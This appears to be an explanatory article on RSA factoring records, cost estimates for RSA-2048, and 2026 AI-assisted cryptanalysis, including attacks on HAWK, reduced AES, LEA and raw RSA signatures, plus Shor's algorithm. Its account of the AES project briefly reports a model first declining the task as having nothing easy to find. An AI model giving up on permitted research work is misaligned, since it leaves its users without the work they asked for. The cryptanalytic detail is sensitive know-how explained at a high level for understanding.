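A list from MathWorld (2005) gives the dates of the early factorizations: RSA-100 in April 1991, RSA-129 in 1994, the 512-bit RSA-155 in August 1999 and RSA-200 in May 2005. Teams didn't factor RSA-150 until 2004, five years after the larger RSA-155. RSA-896 carried a prize of $75,000, but the contest closed in 2007. Other teams have since factored the remaining numbers up to 768 bits.

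The table gives the records since 2009. A core-year is one processor core running for a year, and a GPU-day is one graphics chip running for a day.

| Number | Bits | Date | Team | Hardware | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSA-768 | 768 | December 2009 | Thorsten Kleinjung and 12 colleagues | many hundreds of machines | almost 2,000 core-years (2.2 GHz AMD Opteron) |
| RSA-240 | 795 | December 2019 | Fabrice Boudot and 5 colleagues | research clusters in France, Germany and the US | 900 to 1,000 core-years (2.1 GHz Intel Xeon Gold) |
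| RSA-250 | 829 | February 2020 | the RSA-240 team | tens of thousands of machines | 2,700 core-years (same Xeon) |
| RSA-260 | 862 | September 2026 | Eric Lu of Cognition, with Devin agents | clusters of graphics chips | 4,900 GPU-days, about 414,000 dollars |
| RSA-896 | 896 | September 2026 | Steve Weis of Anthropic, with Claude | up to 2,048 graphics chips | about 10 days, so at most 20,000 GPU-days |

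### The records of 2019 and 2020

RSA-240 should take a little over twice as much work to factor as RSA-768, according to the running-time formula for the number field sieve, but it took about half as many core-years. Faster processors explain some of the difference, but software improved too. *New Record Set for Cracking Encryption Keys* credits algorithmic advances with reducing the computation well below what people expected from earlier records and Moore's law.

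The team also computed a discrete logarithm, the problem behind traditional Diffie–Hellman, modulo a 795-bit prime. According to the announcement quoted in Schneier's *RSA-240 Factored* (2019), nobody had previously broken both records together on the same hardware and software. The two computations took about 4,000 core-years in total, more than three-quarters of it for the logarithm. Researchers had commonly believed that discrete logarithms were at least ten times harder than factoring at the same size, but the measured ratio was about three. A Diffie–Hellman prime therefore offers less extra security over an RSA modulus of the same length than people had thought.

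RSA-250 was factored less than three months later, according to the dates in LORIA's *Integer Factoring Records*. Sieving took 2,450 core-years and the linear algebra took 250, according to the announcement in *RSA-250 Factored* (Schneier, 2020). All of this work used CADO-NFS, an open-source implementation of the number field sieve developed at Inria Nancy in France.

### RSA-260

Lu used AI to factor RSA-260, as shown in the technical description he published six days after obtaining the factors. Scientific American reported that he had apparently used none. According to Root.cz's *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti*, Lu ran the number field sieve with a heavily optimized version of CADO-NFS and moved the computationally demanding stages to graphics chips.

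*Cofactorization on Graphics Processing Units* describes an older design that used a GTX 580 card for one step, factoring what was left of each candidate number after the sieve had removed its small primes. Ordinary processors did the sieving, which needs a lot of memory. Lu also ran the sieving and the linear algebra on graphics chips.

Polynomial selection took 643 GPU-days, sieving 3,813 and linear algebra 467. The sieve produced 13.85 billion relations, which are pairs $(a, b)$ that pass both smoothness tests, and 8.3 billion of them were distinct. The program condensed these into a matrix with about 656 million rows and 98.4 billion nonzero entries. The main computation lasted about two weeks, equivalent to some 300 chips running continuously. The 414,000-dollar figure is an estimate at market prices, since Lu used spare capacity.

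On the older CPU setup, RSA-260 would have taken roughly 7,000 to 8,000 core-years, based on the formula and Thomé's estimate of three times RSA-250. Lu needed 13.4 GPU-years, so each GPU did the work of 500 to 600 CPU cores. That ratio reflects both the speed of the chips and the quality of the code, so it doesn't show how much each contributed. Lu estimates that the practical cost of sieving fell about tenfold from the best publicly known level.

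Devin, Cognition's coding agent, contributed engineering work by helping to write and optimize the code for the graphics chips, tune the parameters and organize the runs. Lu stresses that none of this is a new mathematical attack on RSA. It is hard to tell how much of the tenfold saving engineers would have achieved without agents, because no comparable project has been done without them. Still, one engineer and his agents took the record from a team of six specialists, building on software the team had spent years developing.

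### RSA-896

Less is public about how Weis factored RSA-896 later that month. Freedom Bunker's *After Musk Says He Has “Heard This From A Few People”* (2026) reports that he had help from Claude and used up to 2,048 high-end graphics chips. It does not report how Claude helped or which algorithm he ran. Weis said the work does not affect RSA-2048.

The computing time Weis used gives no reason to think that Claude found a better algorithm than the number field sieve. By the formula, RSA-896 takes about 2.6 times as much work as RSA-260, or some 12,700 GPU-days with software as good as Lu's. Weis's run used at most about 20,000, so the number field sieve could have done the job. With a much better algorithm, Weis probably wouldn't have needed 2,048 chips. The two runs may have used different chips, so this comparison can't reveal a small improvement.

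### Scaling up to RSA-2048

RSA-250 is the best starting point for an extrapolation because its team measured the cost on a standard processor. Multiplying that cost by the formula's ratio of about $2^{38}$, or $2.3 \times 10^{11}$, gives

$$2{,}700 \times 2.3 \times 10^{11} \approx 6 \times 10^{14}\ \text{core-years}.$$

A million cores would need about 600 million years to factor a 2,048-bit modulus. This calculation drops the formula's lower-order terms, but the formula can be checked at smaller sizes. It predicts a 2.7-fold increase in computing time between RSA-240 and RSA-250, and the measured increase was between 2.7 and 3. For a 1,024-bit modulus it predicts about 540,000 core-years, while *Des chercheurs publient une nouvelle méthode pour casser les signatures RSA* gives a range of 500,000 to 1,000,000. The 2,048-bit estimate has no such check and could easily be wrong by a factor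 of ten or more, though an error of that size would not make the key practical to factor.

Graphics chips help the attacker, but not enough to make factoring RSA-2048 practical. It would take about 90 billion times as much work as factoring RSA-260. That comes to $1.2 \times 10^{12}$ GPU-years, or 37 quadrillion dollars at Lu's prices, about 300 years of world economic output. The matrix is also a problem. Its number of rows grows roughly with the square root of the total work, so it would have about 200 trillion rows, and storing the positions of its nonzero entries would take well over 100 petabytes.

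How much better an algorithm would have to be depends on how much the attacker can spend on one key. The next table uses Lu's program as the baseline.

| Computing available for one key | Cost at Lu's prices, in dollars | Speed-up needed |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 chips for a year | 3 billion | 12 million ($2^{24}$) |
| 100,000 chips for a month | 260 million | 150 million ($2^{27}$) |
| The same as for RSA-260 | 414,000 | 90 billion ($2^{36}$) |
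| 1,000 chips for an hour | 3,500 | 11 trillion ($2^{43}$) |

Even reaching the first row, a year's work for a large data centre, would require seven successive tenfold gains like the one Lu reports for sieving. These would very likely have to come from new mathematics, because each round of engineering optimization leaves less waste for the next to remove.

The change in the mathematics could look modest, though. For numbers of a special form, such as the ninth Fermat number, the constant in the sieve's running-time formula is about 1.526 instead of 1.923. If someone found a way to make ordinary RSA moduli as easy to factor, the formula would give a speed-up of about 18 million at 2,048 bits, which is enough for the first row. Lowering the exponent from 1/3 to 1/4 while keeping the constant would give a speed-up of about $2^{42}$, and a thousand chips would then finish in roughly three hours.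 The lower-order terms could offset much of either gain.

### An attack the records did not predict

The UC San Diego and Inria Nancy attack on raw RSA already achieves something close to the first of those improvements, but for a different task, forging signatures without factoring the modulus. *Des chercheurs publient une nouvelle méthode pour casser les signatures RSA* reports that the attack brings the computation required close to that of the special-form sieve.

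The researchers carried it out against a 1,024-bit key held in a commercial hardware security module. After collecting the module's answers they no longer needed access to it. The preparation took 1,380 core-years, spread over five months on a university cluster, and each new signature then takes another 180. They used no graphics chips and no AI. (Google DeepMind's agents have since sped up attacks of this kind on 1,024-bit keys, as Леви reports.)

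The preparation took about half as much computing as factoring RSA-250. Anyone judging 1,024-bit keys by the factoring record alone would have thought an attacker needed 200 times as much computing as for RSA-250. For a device that signs whatever it receives, that estimate was far too high.

The attack's advantage over factoring is also much smaller in practice than in theory. Tom's Hardware gives operation counts of $2^{80}$ for factoring a 1,024-bit modulus and $2^{65}$ for the attack, a factor of about 33,000. The core-years differ by a factor of only about 400 to 700. A new factoring method could lose a similar share of its theoretical advantage when run.

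### Choosing key sizes

Nadia Heninger, a member of the RSA-250 team, says in *New record set for cryptographic challenge* (2020) that researchers need regular records to keep advice on key sizes up to date. A record shows how much computation one size takes, the formula extends that estimate to larger sizes, and the standards bodies add a margin for faster hardware and better software. This reasoning works well as long as attackers use known methods. Cook puts RSA-260 at a security level of 74 bits, meaning that breaking it takes about as much work as trying every 74-bit key of a symmetric cipher. The usual figure for RSA-2048 is 112 bits, so breaking it takes about $2^{38}$ times as much work, which is close to the extrapolation above.

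Factoring a 1,024-bit modulus takes about 78 times as much work as factoring RSA-260. At Lu's prices, it would cost about $32 million and take half a year on 2,048 chips, provided the linear algebra can run efficiently at that scale. No one has publicly factored RSA-1024, but a government or a large AI company could afford to try.

Old record factorizations are also now cheap to repeat. RSA-155, a 512-bit number first factored in 1999, took about 700 GPU-hours with Paderborn University's *cuda-mpqs*, a program that runs the older quadratic sieve entirely on graphics chips. With 64 H100 chips sieving in parallel, the job takes less than a day and would cost about 2,500 dollars at the rate Lu assumed. RSA-100 takes less than a minute on a single H100. These results matter for old equipment because some systems kept using 512-bit keys long after 1999.

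The factoring record grew by about 16 bits a year from RSA-100 to RSA-896. At that rate, it would reach 2,048 bits near the end of the century. But the pace has been uneven. The record grew by only 61 bits between 2009 and 2020, then by 67 bits in September 2026 alone.

### Secret methods and unused capacity

A factoring record is a lower limit on what people can factor. The RSA-250 record stood for six years, although Thomé told Scientific American that RSA-260 was "certainly feasible" and only needed someone willing to devote the computing time. Organizations that break codes for a living have little reason to publish their results, and a better algorithm kept secret would not show up in a list of challenge numbers. There is a precedent for such secrecy in GCHQ, which did not disclose Cocks's system for many years.

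This is why the record list couldn't settle the rumour about RSA-2048 in November 2026. Freedom Bunker reports that Germany's Federal Office for Information Security was reviewing the claim "intensively" and would not assess it further until it had finished. The RSA-896 run provides some indirect evidence. In September, an Anthropic engineer with access to Claude still used up to 2,048 chips on a number less than half as long as an RSA-2048 modulus, which suggests that he had no method that needed far less computation at the time. The run is not evidence about other laboratories, or about what Anthropic's models could do two months later.

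## Experiments with AI systems on factoring and code-breaking

Researchers have tried to break cryptography with AI in two ways. Some train a neural network on solved examples to output the factors of a given modulus. Others give a language model the published literature and a computer and ask it to find a better algorithm. The trained networks have only factored numbers that any laptop can factor in a fraction of a second. Language models used in the second way have found new attacks on several schemes, including some uses of RSA, but no published method from a language model factors a single RSA modulus faster than existing methods.

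Training networks on encrypted data is easy to confuse with using language models as mathematicians. *AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption* (2026) corrects an article its author published in June 2025, which had claimed that AI attacks software and the people using it, "never the math". The earlier article was mostly about networks trained on encrypted data, and its reasoning about them still stands. It included only two sentences on language models as mathematicians, the approach that led to the following year's attacks.

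### Networks trained to output factors

The largest number that a trained network has helped to factor has 68 bits. O'Donoghue, Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported this result in *Semiprime Factorization with Discrete Diffusion and Beam Search* (2026). Kārlis Freivalds and colleagues set the previous record of 56 bits in 2023.

The DeepMind network reads the modulus in binary, followed by the bits of its two prime factors with a stretch of each hidden, and learns to fill in the hidden bits. To factor a new number, it starts with all the bits of the primes hidden and predicts them. It then hides a random stretch of its prediction, fills that stretch in again, and repeats this for hundreds or thousands of rounds. The network has no built-in number theory. The table shows how often it found the exact factors in a test of 1,024 numbers.

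| Maximum length of each prime | After 1,024 rounds | After 16,384 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 15 bits | 65% | 88% |
| 20 bits | 1.9% | 8.3% |
| 34 bits | 0% | 0% |

Extra rounds improve the success rate, but adding five bits to each prime lowers it drastically. Even the best result compares poorly with dividing by every odd number up to $2^{15}$, which takes at most 16,384 divisions and never fails.

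The 68-bit success relied on a method Don Coppersmith introduced in 1996, which quickly recovers a whole prime factor from roughly the leading half of its bits. For 34-bit primes, the network therefore had to get only the first 18 bits right. The group trained a network with 12 billion parameters on 1.8 billion examples and gave it one try at each of 15,523 numbers of 68 bits, and it succeeded on one of them.

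One success is about what chance would produce. O'Donoghue and colleagues calculated the expected number of successes for an untrained program that picks one factor at random from the possible range and divides to get the other. That number is 0.62, so the program would succeed at least once in about 46% of repetitions. In their abstract they call the result a new frontier for this kind of factoring, but in their analysis they attribute it to a rough guess about size that happened to land on the right answer. Pollard's rho, a method from 1975, factors a 68-bit number in roughly a hundred thousand simple steps.

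A bigger network is also unlikely to help. Each additional bit in the primes roughly doubled the training needed to reach a given accuracy. If that continued from 15-bit primes to the 1,024-bit primes of RSA-2048, the training would grow by a factor of $2^{1009}$, while the number field sieve needs about $2^{117}$ operations in total. The network also can't supply the roughly 512 correct leading bits that Coppersmith's method would need, because after the first four bits its chance of getting the next one right was close to 50%.

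The good results on small numbers also depended on the network having seen the prime factors in training, although the test numbers themselves were new. There are only 43,390 primes below $2^{19}$, and each appeared about 75,000 times in a typical training run at that size. RSA-2048 has more than $10^{305}$ possible primes, so a network will never have seen the ones in a real key and would have to learn a rule that works on unfamiliar primes. O'Donoghue and colleagues think there is almost nothing of that kind to learn in factoring, because changing one bit of the modulus changes the factors completely.

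### AI agents looking for a factoring algorithm

A language model doing research has to find a factoring procedure, which can work on primes that nobody has seen before. It does not have to recognize the factors by looking at the modulus.

The agent-factoring project had AI agents search for a faster factoring method. In 27 hours they tried about 530 approaches, and none improved on the exponent of 1/3 in the running time of the number field sieve. The project put the chance of a breakthrough at 2 to 3%. The agents' failure is weak evidence that no better method exists, because they had an average of about three minutes per approach if they worked on one at a time. Even if they worked in parallel, few approaches can have received the days of work that AI systems have needed for successful attacks elsewhere.

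Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, has set an open challenge called *Improve the Best-known Classical Factorization Algorithms*. A contestant submits a Python program and chooses the size of the primes. The program has half an hour to factor numbers that were not disclosed in advance. To score at all, it must be about 160,000 times faster than the best known method is estimated to be. That threshold is the product of 16 for running on several processor cores, 10 for errors in the estimate, and 1,000 for the algorithmic gain the organizers want. A program that uses the full half hour must therefore factor a number that would take existing methods about nine years on a single core.

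On 24 November 2026, Epoch still listed the challenge as unsolved. The high threshold rules out speedups that come only from clever programming, but it would also reject a new algorithm that was only a hundred times faster. A winning program wouldn't necessarily threaten RSA, because a contestant may choose numbers with one small prime factor and beat the existing method for such numbers. A win on numbers with two large prime factors, the kind RSA uses, would be alarming. If the program won because its running time grew more slowly as numbers got longer, its advantage would be larger at 2,048 bits than at the sizes the test can handle.

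Google's Cogentic system has produced the only notable AI result about general factoring on ordinary computers, the claimed proof of a running time with exponent 1/3. Exame reports that one component assigns research directions, agents try to build proofs along them, other agents check those proofs for gaps, and the system keeps whatever survives for later rounds. According to Google's documentation, people supplied only the starting prompt. If the proof holds up, AI agents can work through the relevant number theory at length without help, though Cogentic did not find a faster factoring method.

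*Reducing RSA-2048 Factoring Resources Below One Billion Toffolis* (2026) uses a language model to lower the estimated resources needed for quantum factoring with Shor's algorithm.

### A benchmark for cryptanalysis

Outside factoring, language models have done much better. *CryptanalysisBench* (2026) is a set of 191 tasks that Anthropic built with academics at ETH Zurich, Tel Aviv University and TU Berlin. Most of its schemes come from four NIST competitions, in which designers submit algorithms and others try to break them. The easiest tier contains schemes with known practical attacks. The middle tier contains full-strength and weakened versions of schemes that nobody had broken in practice, and the hardest contains algorithms in everyday use.

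The five models tested were Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Mythos 5, GPT-5.5, and the open-weights GLM-5.2. They broke between 65% and 86% of the schemes in the easiest tier, according to the abstract in Schneier on Security's *Measuring LLMs’ Ability to Perform Cryptanalysis* (2026). Those figures are hard to interpret because the models' training data may have described the known attacks. In the more revealing middle tier, each model broke 6 to 12 schemes at full strength and 24 to 61 weakened variants.

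Some of the attacks were new. Two Claude models independently found that an attacker could recover the full 128-bit key of SpoC, a scheme for encrypting and authenticating messages, after only two queries. A third model found an error in the published security proof of KINDI, a key-establishment scheme, and turned it into a working attack. Neither scheme became a deployed standard, so they had probably received far less study than RSA. Still, the models broke the complete designs, and a computer can check a recovered key immediately.

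### HAWK

The strongest published AI attack on a serious candidate for wide use is against HAWK, a lattice-based digital signature scheme. NIST asked in 2022 for new signature schemes that would resist quantum computers, and by mid-2026 HAWK had survived two rounds of expert review. On 28 July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported that Claude Mythos Preview had roughly halved HAWK's effective key strength.

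Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, posted *Summary of the HAWK attack* on the blog A Few Thoughts on Cryptographic Engineering. Claude wrote the plain-language account, and Green warned that it could contain errors. A lattice is a grid of points that can be described in many ways. According to the summary, HAWK's private key is a tidy description of a grid, made of short directions, and the public key is a scrambled description of the same grid. Anyone who can turn the scrambled description into a tidy one can sign as the owner.

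To keep its keys small, HAWK builds its grids from polynomials under the rule that $x^n = -1$, where $n$ is a power of two. The rule still holds if we replace $x$ with $-x$, because $n$ is even. So the replacement turns every correct calculation into another correct one. With $n = 4$, for example,

$$(1 + x)(1 + x^3) = x + x^3,\qquad (1 - x)(1 - x^3) = -x - x^3.$$

Earlier attacks on this family of schemes had used a different symmetry. In 2025 van Gent and Pulles proved that a suitable additional symmetry would halve the size of the problem, but nobody knew of one for HAWK. Mythos showed that replacing $x$ with $-x$ leads to one. An attacker can compute a smaller lattice from the public key, and a shortest vector in that lattice gives the symmetry required for van Gent and Pulles's method. For HAWK-512, the smaller of the two main versions, the hardest step becomes a search for shortest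 vectors in 257 dimensions. Finding a HAWK-512 key should now take no more than $2^{108}$ operations, where the earlier estimate was $2^{150}$. The estimate for HAWK-1024 is now $2^{182}$ operations instead of $2^{288}$.

Both are still far out of reach. Anthropic tested the attack on HAWK-256, a small version that the designers had published as a challenge. The Hacker News (2026) gives an expected running time of three hours and 42 minutes on a 96-core server.

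Finding, developing and checking the attack took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000 in computing. The human operator had a background in theoretical computer science but was not a lattice specialist, and mostly gave advice on things like keeping track of ideas and choosing software. Several copies of the model worked at once. One considered the decisive idea and rejected it as infeasible, a second found a way to make it work, and the two exchanged messages until they agreed.

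People had already contributed a good deal before the 60 hours began. Van Gent and Pulles had said what kind of object to look for, and NIST had asked in its report for closer study of HAWK's particular number system. Green argues in A Few Thoughts on Cryptographic Engineering that the attack contains no fundamentally new mathematics and comes from applying known tools more thoroughly than anyone had before. That is a reason to worry about other schemes that few people have examined, but less of a reason to expect a breakthrough in factoring, where specialists have spent more than thirty years combining the known tools.

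Hengyi Luo posted another attack on HAWK, found with GPT-5.6 and little human guidance. It is weaker than Anthropic's, requiring a search in 385 dimensions for HAWK-512, but it uses a different mathematical approach. Anthropic's result is hard to dismiss as luck because a rival company's model was used to find an attack on the same scheme independently.

HAWK's designers could have restored its strength by roughly doubling the size of its keys, but small keys were its main attraction. The designers later withdrew the scheme. Other lattice schemes were unaffected, because the attack depends on the symmetry in HAWK's construction.

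### Seven rounds of AES

Anthropic's other July result is an attack on a weakened version of AES. AES-128 scrambles each block of data in ten steps called rounds. Cryptographers routinely attack versions with fewer rounds to gauge the full cipher's safety margin. The best attack of its kind on seven rounds dated from 2013.

That attack builds an enormous table in advance and then looks up values computed from encrypted messages. For each candidate, it has to guess several bytes of the key. Mythos found a fingerprint of the data that stays the same whatever the value of one of those bytes, so the attacker doesn't have to guess that byte and needs 256 times fewer guesses. But the fingerprint takes a lot of computation, and the model needed several further tricks to keep this extra work from exceeding the work saved. The estimated running time falls from $2^{99}$ to between $2^{89}$ and $2^{92}$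 operations, a speed-up of 200 to 800 times.

The headline figure makes the attack look more practical than it is, because the victim must still encrypt $2^{105}$ messages of the attacker's choosing, which would fill about $6 \times 10^{32}$ bytes. If we measure an attack by the larger of its running time and its data requirement, the July attack is no better than before, because its data requirement is the larger of the two. *AI Broke a NIST Candidate* points to a rebalanced version in the same paper that lowers this measure from $2^{99}$ to $2^{96.3}$, a factor of about 6.5. Nobody can run either version, and full AES has three more rounds than the reduced cipher they attack.

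At first the model made no serious attempt at the problem and responded that there was nothing easy to find in the most-studied cipher in existence. A researcher told it that models tend to give up on such problems and need prompting, and it rewrote its own instructions to search for new ideas. After directing it to attack seven rounds of the cipher, the researcher sent three substantive messages over the next few days, each telling it to aim higher or stop changing the target. The model found the main idea three days later and produced about a billion tokens of text in all. This attack, too, cost roughly $100,000.

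Checking the attack took much longer. Two Anthropic researchers, who were not cryptographers, needed nearly a month to convince themselves that it was right. They couldn't just run it, as they could with HAWK. Green considers checking the main bottleneck, because models are better at producing results that look real than at producing real ones. *On AI & Cryptanalysis (2026)*, a set of slides by a cryptographer, recommends having models from different companies check each other's work, since their training differs. A fast factoring method would not have this problem, because factors are easy to check.

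Anthropic has also reported an attack on LEA, an international-standard cipher for small devices. The best earlier attack on 13 of its 24 rounds needed $2^{98}$ pairs of messages. The new attack needs fewer than $2^{30}$ messages and runs in under an hour on a desktop computer. The work is preliminary, and the full cipher remains unbroken. Still, the improvement is far larger than the one on AES, which more people have studied.

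### Forging RSA signatures without factoring

RSA became easier to attack in a special setting in 2026, and people made the first advance without AI. The September attack by researchers at UC San Diego and Inria Nancy works against raw RSA, which omits the usual padding.

The toy key with modulus 3233 shows the weakness. Suppose a stranger asks its owner to sign 5 and then 13, and gets back 385 and 413. Multiplying the two signatures gives

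$$385 \times 413 = 159{,}005 \equiv 588 \pmod{3233},$$

and 588 is the owner's signature on 65. The stranger has forged it without learning the primes, because $65 = 5 \times 13$ and raising numbers to a power preserves products.

A real target has hundreds of digits and almost never splits into small primes. The attacker therefore collects billions of signatures and uses techniques from the number field sieve to connect the target to numbers whose signatures are already known. Longer keys still make the attack harder. Tom's Hardware gives $2^{105}$ operations for a 3,072-bit key and $2^{119}$ for a 4,096-bit key. The second figure is more than the $2^{112}$ usually quoted for factoring RSA-2048. Cloudflare's Privacy Pass and Apple's iCloud Private Relay are among the privacy services that still use raw RSA, but their operators should notice billions of requests, so a hardware device that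 nobody monitors is an easier target.

Most RSA software blocks the trick by padding the message with fixed data before signing it. A product of padded numbers will almost never have the right fixed data in the right place. In November, Google DeepMind announced that its AI agents had found a way around some forms of padding. According to Леви, if the attacker controls about half of the signed block or more, forging a padded signature becomes no harder than attacking raw RSA. For 1,024-bit keys, this is 1,600 times better than the best previous attack.

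DeepMind worked with researchers from UC San Diego and Inria, so its attack almost certainly builds on the September one. The reported computing times support this. In a test, DeepMind's program used 3.5 times less processor time, and less than a thousandth of the computing needed to factor the key. If the first comparison is with the 1,380 core-years of preparation for the September attack, the new attack took about 390 core-years. That is less than a thousandth of the 500,000 or more core-years needed to factor a 1,024-bit modulus, which matches the second comparison. The 1,600-fold gain would then be over older attacks on padded signatures.

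The attack can't be used to forge ordinary website certificates, because their signatures don't meet the condition about half the block. The traditional format for these RSA signatures fills most of the block with fixed data and puts a hash of the document in the rest. With a 1,024-bit key, a typical 256-bit hash takes up only a quarter of the block, and an attacker can't choose it freely. The attack's published figures are also for a key size that browsers stopped accepting years ago.

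### Factoring many keys at once

DeepMind's agents also improved batch factoring, in which an attacker tries to factor many moduli of the same length at once. This is the closest published AI result to a practical advance in factoring.

Part of the number field sieve doesn't depend on which modulus the attacker wants to factor. In the earlier example, the program wrote 1649 in base 11 and looked for pairs $(a, b)$ that make $a - 11b$ smooth. Now take a second modulus, $1961 = 37 \times 53$. In base 11 its digits are 1, 5, 2 and 3, so it gets a polynomial of its own,

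$$g(x) = x^3 + 5x^2 + 2x + 3,\qquad g(11) = 1961.$$

The numbers $a - 11b$ are the same as before. The pair $(-1, 1)$ gives $-12$ for both moduli, so the program has to test that number only once. It still has to test the other number, the norm, separately for each modulus. Daniel Bernstein and Tanja Lange worked out in 2014 how much an attacker could save this way.

The agents' version lowers the average cost of each additional 1,024-bit key by a factor of 30 compared with earlier batch methods. The $32 million estimated for a single 1,024-bit key can't be divided by 30, because the saving applies only to additional keys and the estimate came from a different program that attacks one modulus at a time. The saving doesn't help an attacker who wants one particular key, but it might greatly help someone who has recorded traffic under thousands of old 1,024-bit keys, if it holds up outside theory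 in a full-scale run. Neither DeepMind result threatens RSA-2048.

### Anthropic's lattice algorithm

The quantum algorithm that Anthropic published on 30 November is the AI result closest to the mathematics behind the replacements for RSA, though it is unrelated to factoring. The title of the main paper, which Freedom Bunker reported before publication, describes quasi-polynomial algorithms for integral lattices and for "module lattices of small rank over power-of-two cyclotomic rings".

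The second kind is the one that matters for ML-KEM and ML-DSA. A power-of-two cyclotomic ring is the system of polynomials that HAWK uses, in which $x^n = -1$. A module lattice is a grid whose points are short lists of such polynomials, and its rank is roughly the number of polynomials needed to describe a point. ML-KEM keeps $n$ at 256 and uses 2, 3 or 4 polynomials in each secret, depending on the version.

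"Quasi-polynomial" describes what happens when $n$ grows while the rank stays small. Such a running time grows faster than any polynomial but far more slowly than an exponential. A typical formula is

$$2^{(\log_2 n)^c}$$

for some fixed $c$ larger than 1. At $n = 256$, where $\log_2 n = 8$, this gives $2^{64}$ operations if $c = 2$, $2^{512}$ if $c = 3$ and $2^{4096}$ if $c = 4$. These are illustrations and not the paper's own formula, but they show how the figure at real key sizes can exceed $2^{1000}$. For comparison, both standards generate each private key from a 256-bit random seed, so trying every possible seed takes $2^{256}$ attempts. At that size, blind guessing beats the new algorithm by an absurd margin.

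The result is still worrying, because cryptographers had believed this problem was exponentially hard even for quantum computers, and an AI system has helped show that it isn't for small ranks.

### Unpublished failures and successes

Published AI successes so far involve recent cryptographic schemes, weakened versions of older ones, special ways of using RSA, and theoretical bounds. General factoring is probably harder for AI than these problems, but the record is hard to interpret because outsiders see only what laboratories choose to publish.

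Anthropic's figure of $100,000 is the cost of each of two successful projects, and it gives little indication of how many other schemes a laboratory would have to try before breaking one. If one attempt in ten succeeds, the cost per success is closer to a million dollars. Anthropic mentions some disappointing work, including gains of less than tenfold against the Salsa20 cipher and the SHA-1 hash function, but it hasn't published a full list of targets.

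Chris Peikert, a specialist in lattice cryptography, has asked AI laboratories to report their failed attacks as well. Such reports would be particularly useful for factoring, but they would mean little without the name of the model, the computing budget and the ideas it tried. If a laboratory had spent a hundred times as much on factoring as on HAWK, with a model at least as good, and had found nothing, that would be some reason to think factoring resists this kind of research. The only such report discussed here comes from the agent-factoring project, and it covers just over a day of work.

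Successes may also be missing from the public record. In late November, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London noticed that AI companies were publishing few results in cryptography. Digi24's *Inteligența artificială este pe punctul de a face securitatea online inutilă* reports his suspicion that they were hiding such work or selling it to the government. He had no direct evidence, and Anthropic published its lattice algorithm within days.

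Laboratories may have more ordinary reasons for silence. Anthropic told HAWK's designers about the attack in June and gave advance copies of its papers to the US government and industry partners before publishing at the end of July, even though nobody was using HAWK. A laboratory with a practical attack on RSA-2048 would have much stronger reasons to wait, so the lack of a published method in early December is weak evidence about what laboratories have found since the autumn.

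## Quantum computers, the fast factoring method already known

Shor's algorithm, published in 1994, factors numbers in polynomial time, but it needs a quantum computer. It has not broken RSA because nobody is known to have built a large enough machine. Researchers have cut the estimated size of that machine about a thousandfold since 2019, and in 2026 AI systems began to improve the attack too. AI could therefore bring forward the factoring of RSA-2048 even without finding a new method for ordinary computers.

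### Finding a period

Shor's algorithm factors $N$ by working out how often a sequence of powers repeats. Pick a random number $a$ that has no factor in common with $N$. The remainders of $a, a^2, a^3, \ldots$ on division by $N$ eventually return to 1 and then start again. The period $r$ is the smallest power for which $a^r$ leaves remainder 1. If $r$ is even, $N$ divides

$$a^r - 1 = (a^{r/2} - 1)(a^{r/2} + 1),$$

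and Euclid's algorithm usually gets the factors from $\gcd(a^{r/2} \pm 1,\ N)$. This is another congruence of squares, in which the second square is simply 1.

For $N = 15$ and $a = 7$, the remainders are

$$7^1 \equiv 7,\qquad 7^2 \equiv 4,\qquad 7^3 \equiv 13,\qquad 7^4 \equiv 1.$$

So $r = 4$ and $7^{r/2} = 49$, which gives $\gcd(48, 15) = 3$ and $\gcd(50, 15) = 5$. Some choices of $a$ fail, such as $a = 14$, which has period 2 and gives gcds of 1 and 15. For an RSA modulus, at least half of all choices work, so a failure means trying another $a$.

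Only the search for $r$ needs a quantum computer. The period for an RSA-2048 modulus typically has hundreds of digits, and stepping through the powers on an ordinary computer would be even slower than trying every possible factor, as Quanta Magazine points out.

A quantum bit, or qubit, can be in a combination of 0 and 1 called a superposition. A register of qubits can therefore hold many values of $x$ at once, and the machine computes $a^x \bmod N$ for all of them together. Shor's algorithm then applies a quantum Fourier transform before reading the register, because reading it immediately would return a random, useless $x$. The transform makes the components interfere so that most possible readings cancel out.

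In the example, four qubits hold $x = 0$ to 15. The remainder is 4 when $x$ is 2, 6, 10 or 14, values that are four apart. After the transform, the only possible readings are 0, 4, 8 and 12, the multiples of $16/r$. A reading of 12 gives the fraction $12/16 = 3/4$, whose denominator is the period. A reading of 8 gives $1/2$ and wrongly suggests a period of 2, but an ordinary computer can check that $7^2$ doesn't leave remainder 1 and start another run.

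The same procedure breaks elliptic-curve schemes. In these schemes, the public key $Q$ is a fixed point $G$ added to itself $d$ times, where $d$ is the private key. The quantum computer evaluates $aG - bQ$ for many pairs $(a, b)$ at once. Since $Q = dG$, the result equals $(a - bd)G$, which stays the same when $a$ increases by $d$ and $b$ increases by 1. The Fourier transform recovers $d$ from this repetition. The procedure breaks Diffie–Hellman in the same way, with powers in place of multiples of a point. Shor's algorithm relies only on the repetition, so it works on elliptic curves even though sieving doesn't.

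### Estimates for RSA-2048

Good qubits today make an error about once in a thousand operations, while the attack takes billions. Error correction addresses this by spreading each reliable "logical" qubit over many physical ones. Running time depends mostly on the number of Toffoli gates, operations that flip one bit if two others are both 1, because these take a lot of resources to protect from errors. Researchers therefore count logical qubits and Toffoli gates first, then convert the totals into physical qubits and hours for a particular kind of machine.

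*How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers in 8 hours* (Gidney and Ekerå, 2019) estimates that this would take 20 million physical qubits. The estimate assumes a flat grid of superconducting qubits in which only neighbours interact, a gate error rate of 0.1%, and one round of error correction every microsecond.

*How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers with less than a million noisy qubits* (Gidney, 2025) reduced the number of noisy qubits needed to a twentieth of what the 2019 design required. Much of the saving comes from an idea by Clémence Chevignard, Pierre-Alain Fouque and André Schrottenloher, which replaces arithmetic on 2,048-bit numbers with arithmetic on remainders. Any whole number below 105, for example, can be identified from its remainders on division by 3, 5 and 7. Gidney's circuit works through about 21,000 primes of 21 bits one after another, reusing the same small workspace, and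 adds each prime's contribution to a 33-bit running total. It needs 1,399 logical qubits where the 2019 design needed about 6,200, but it takes more computation, with 6.5 billion Toffoli gates against 2.7 billion.

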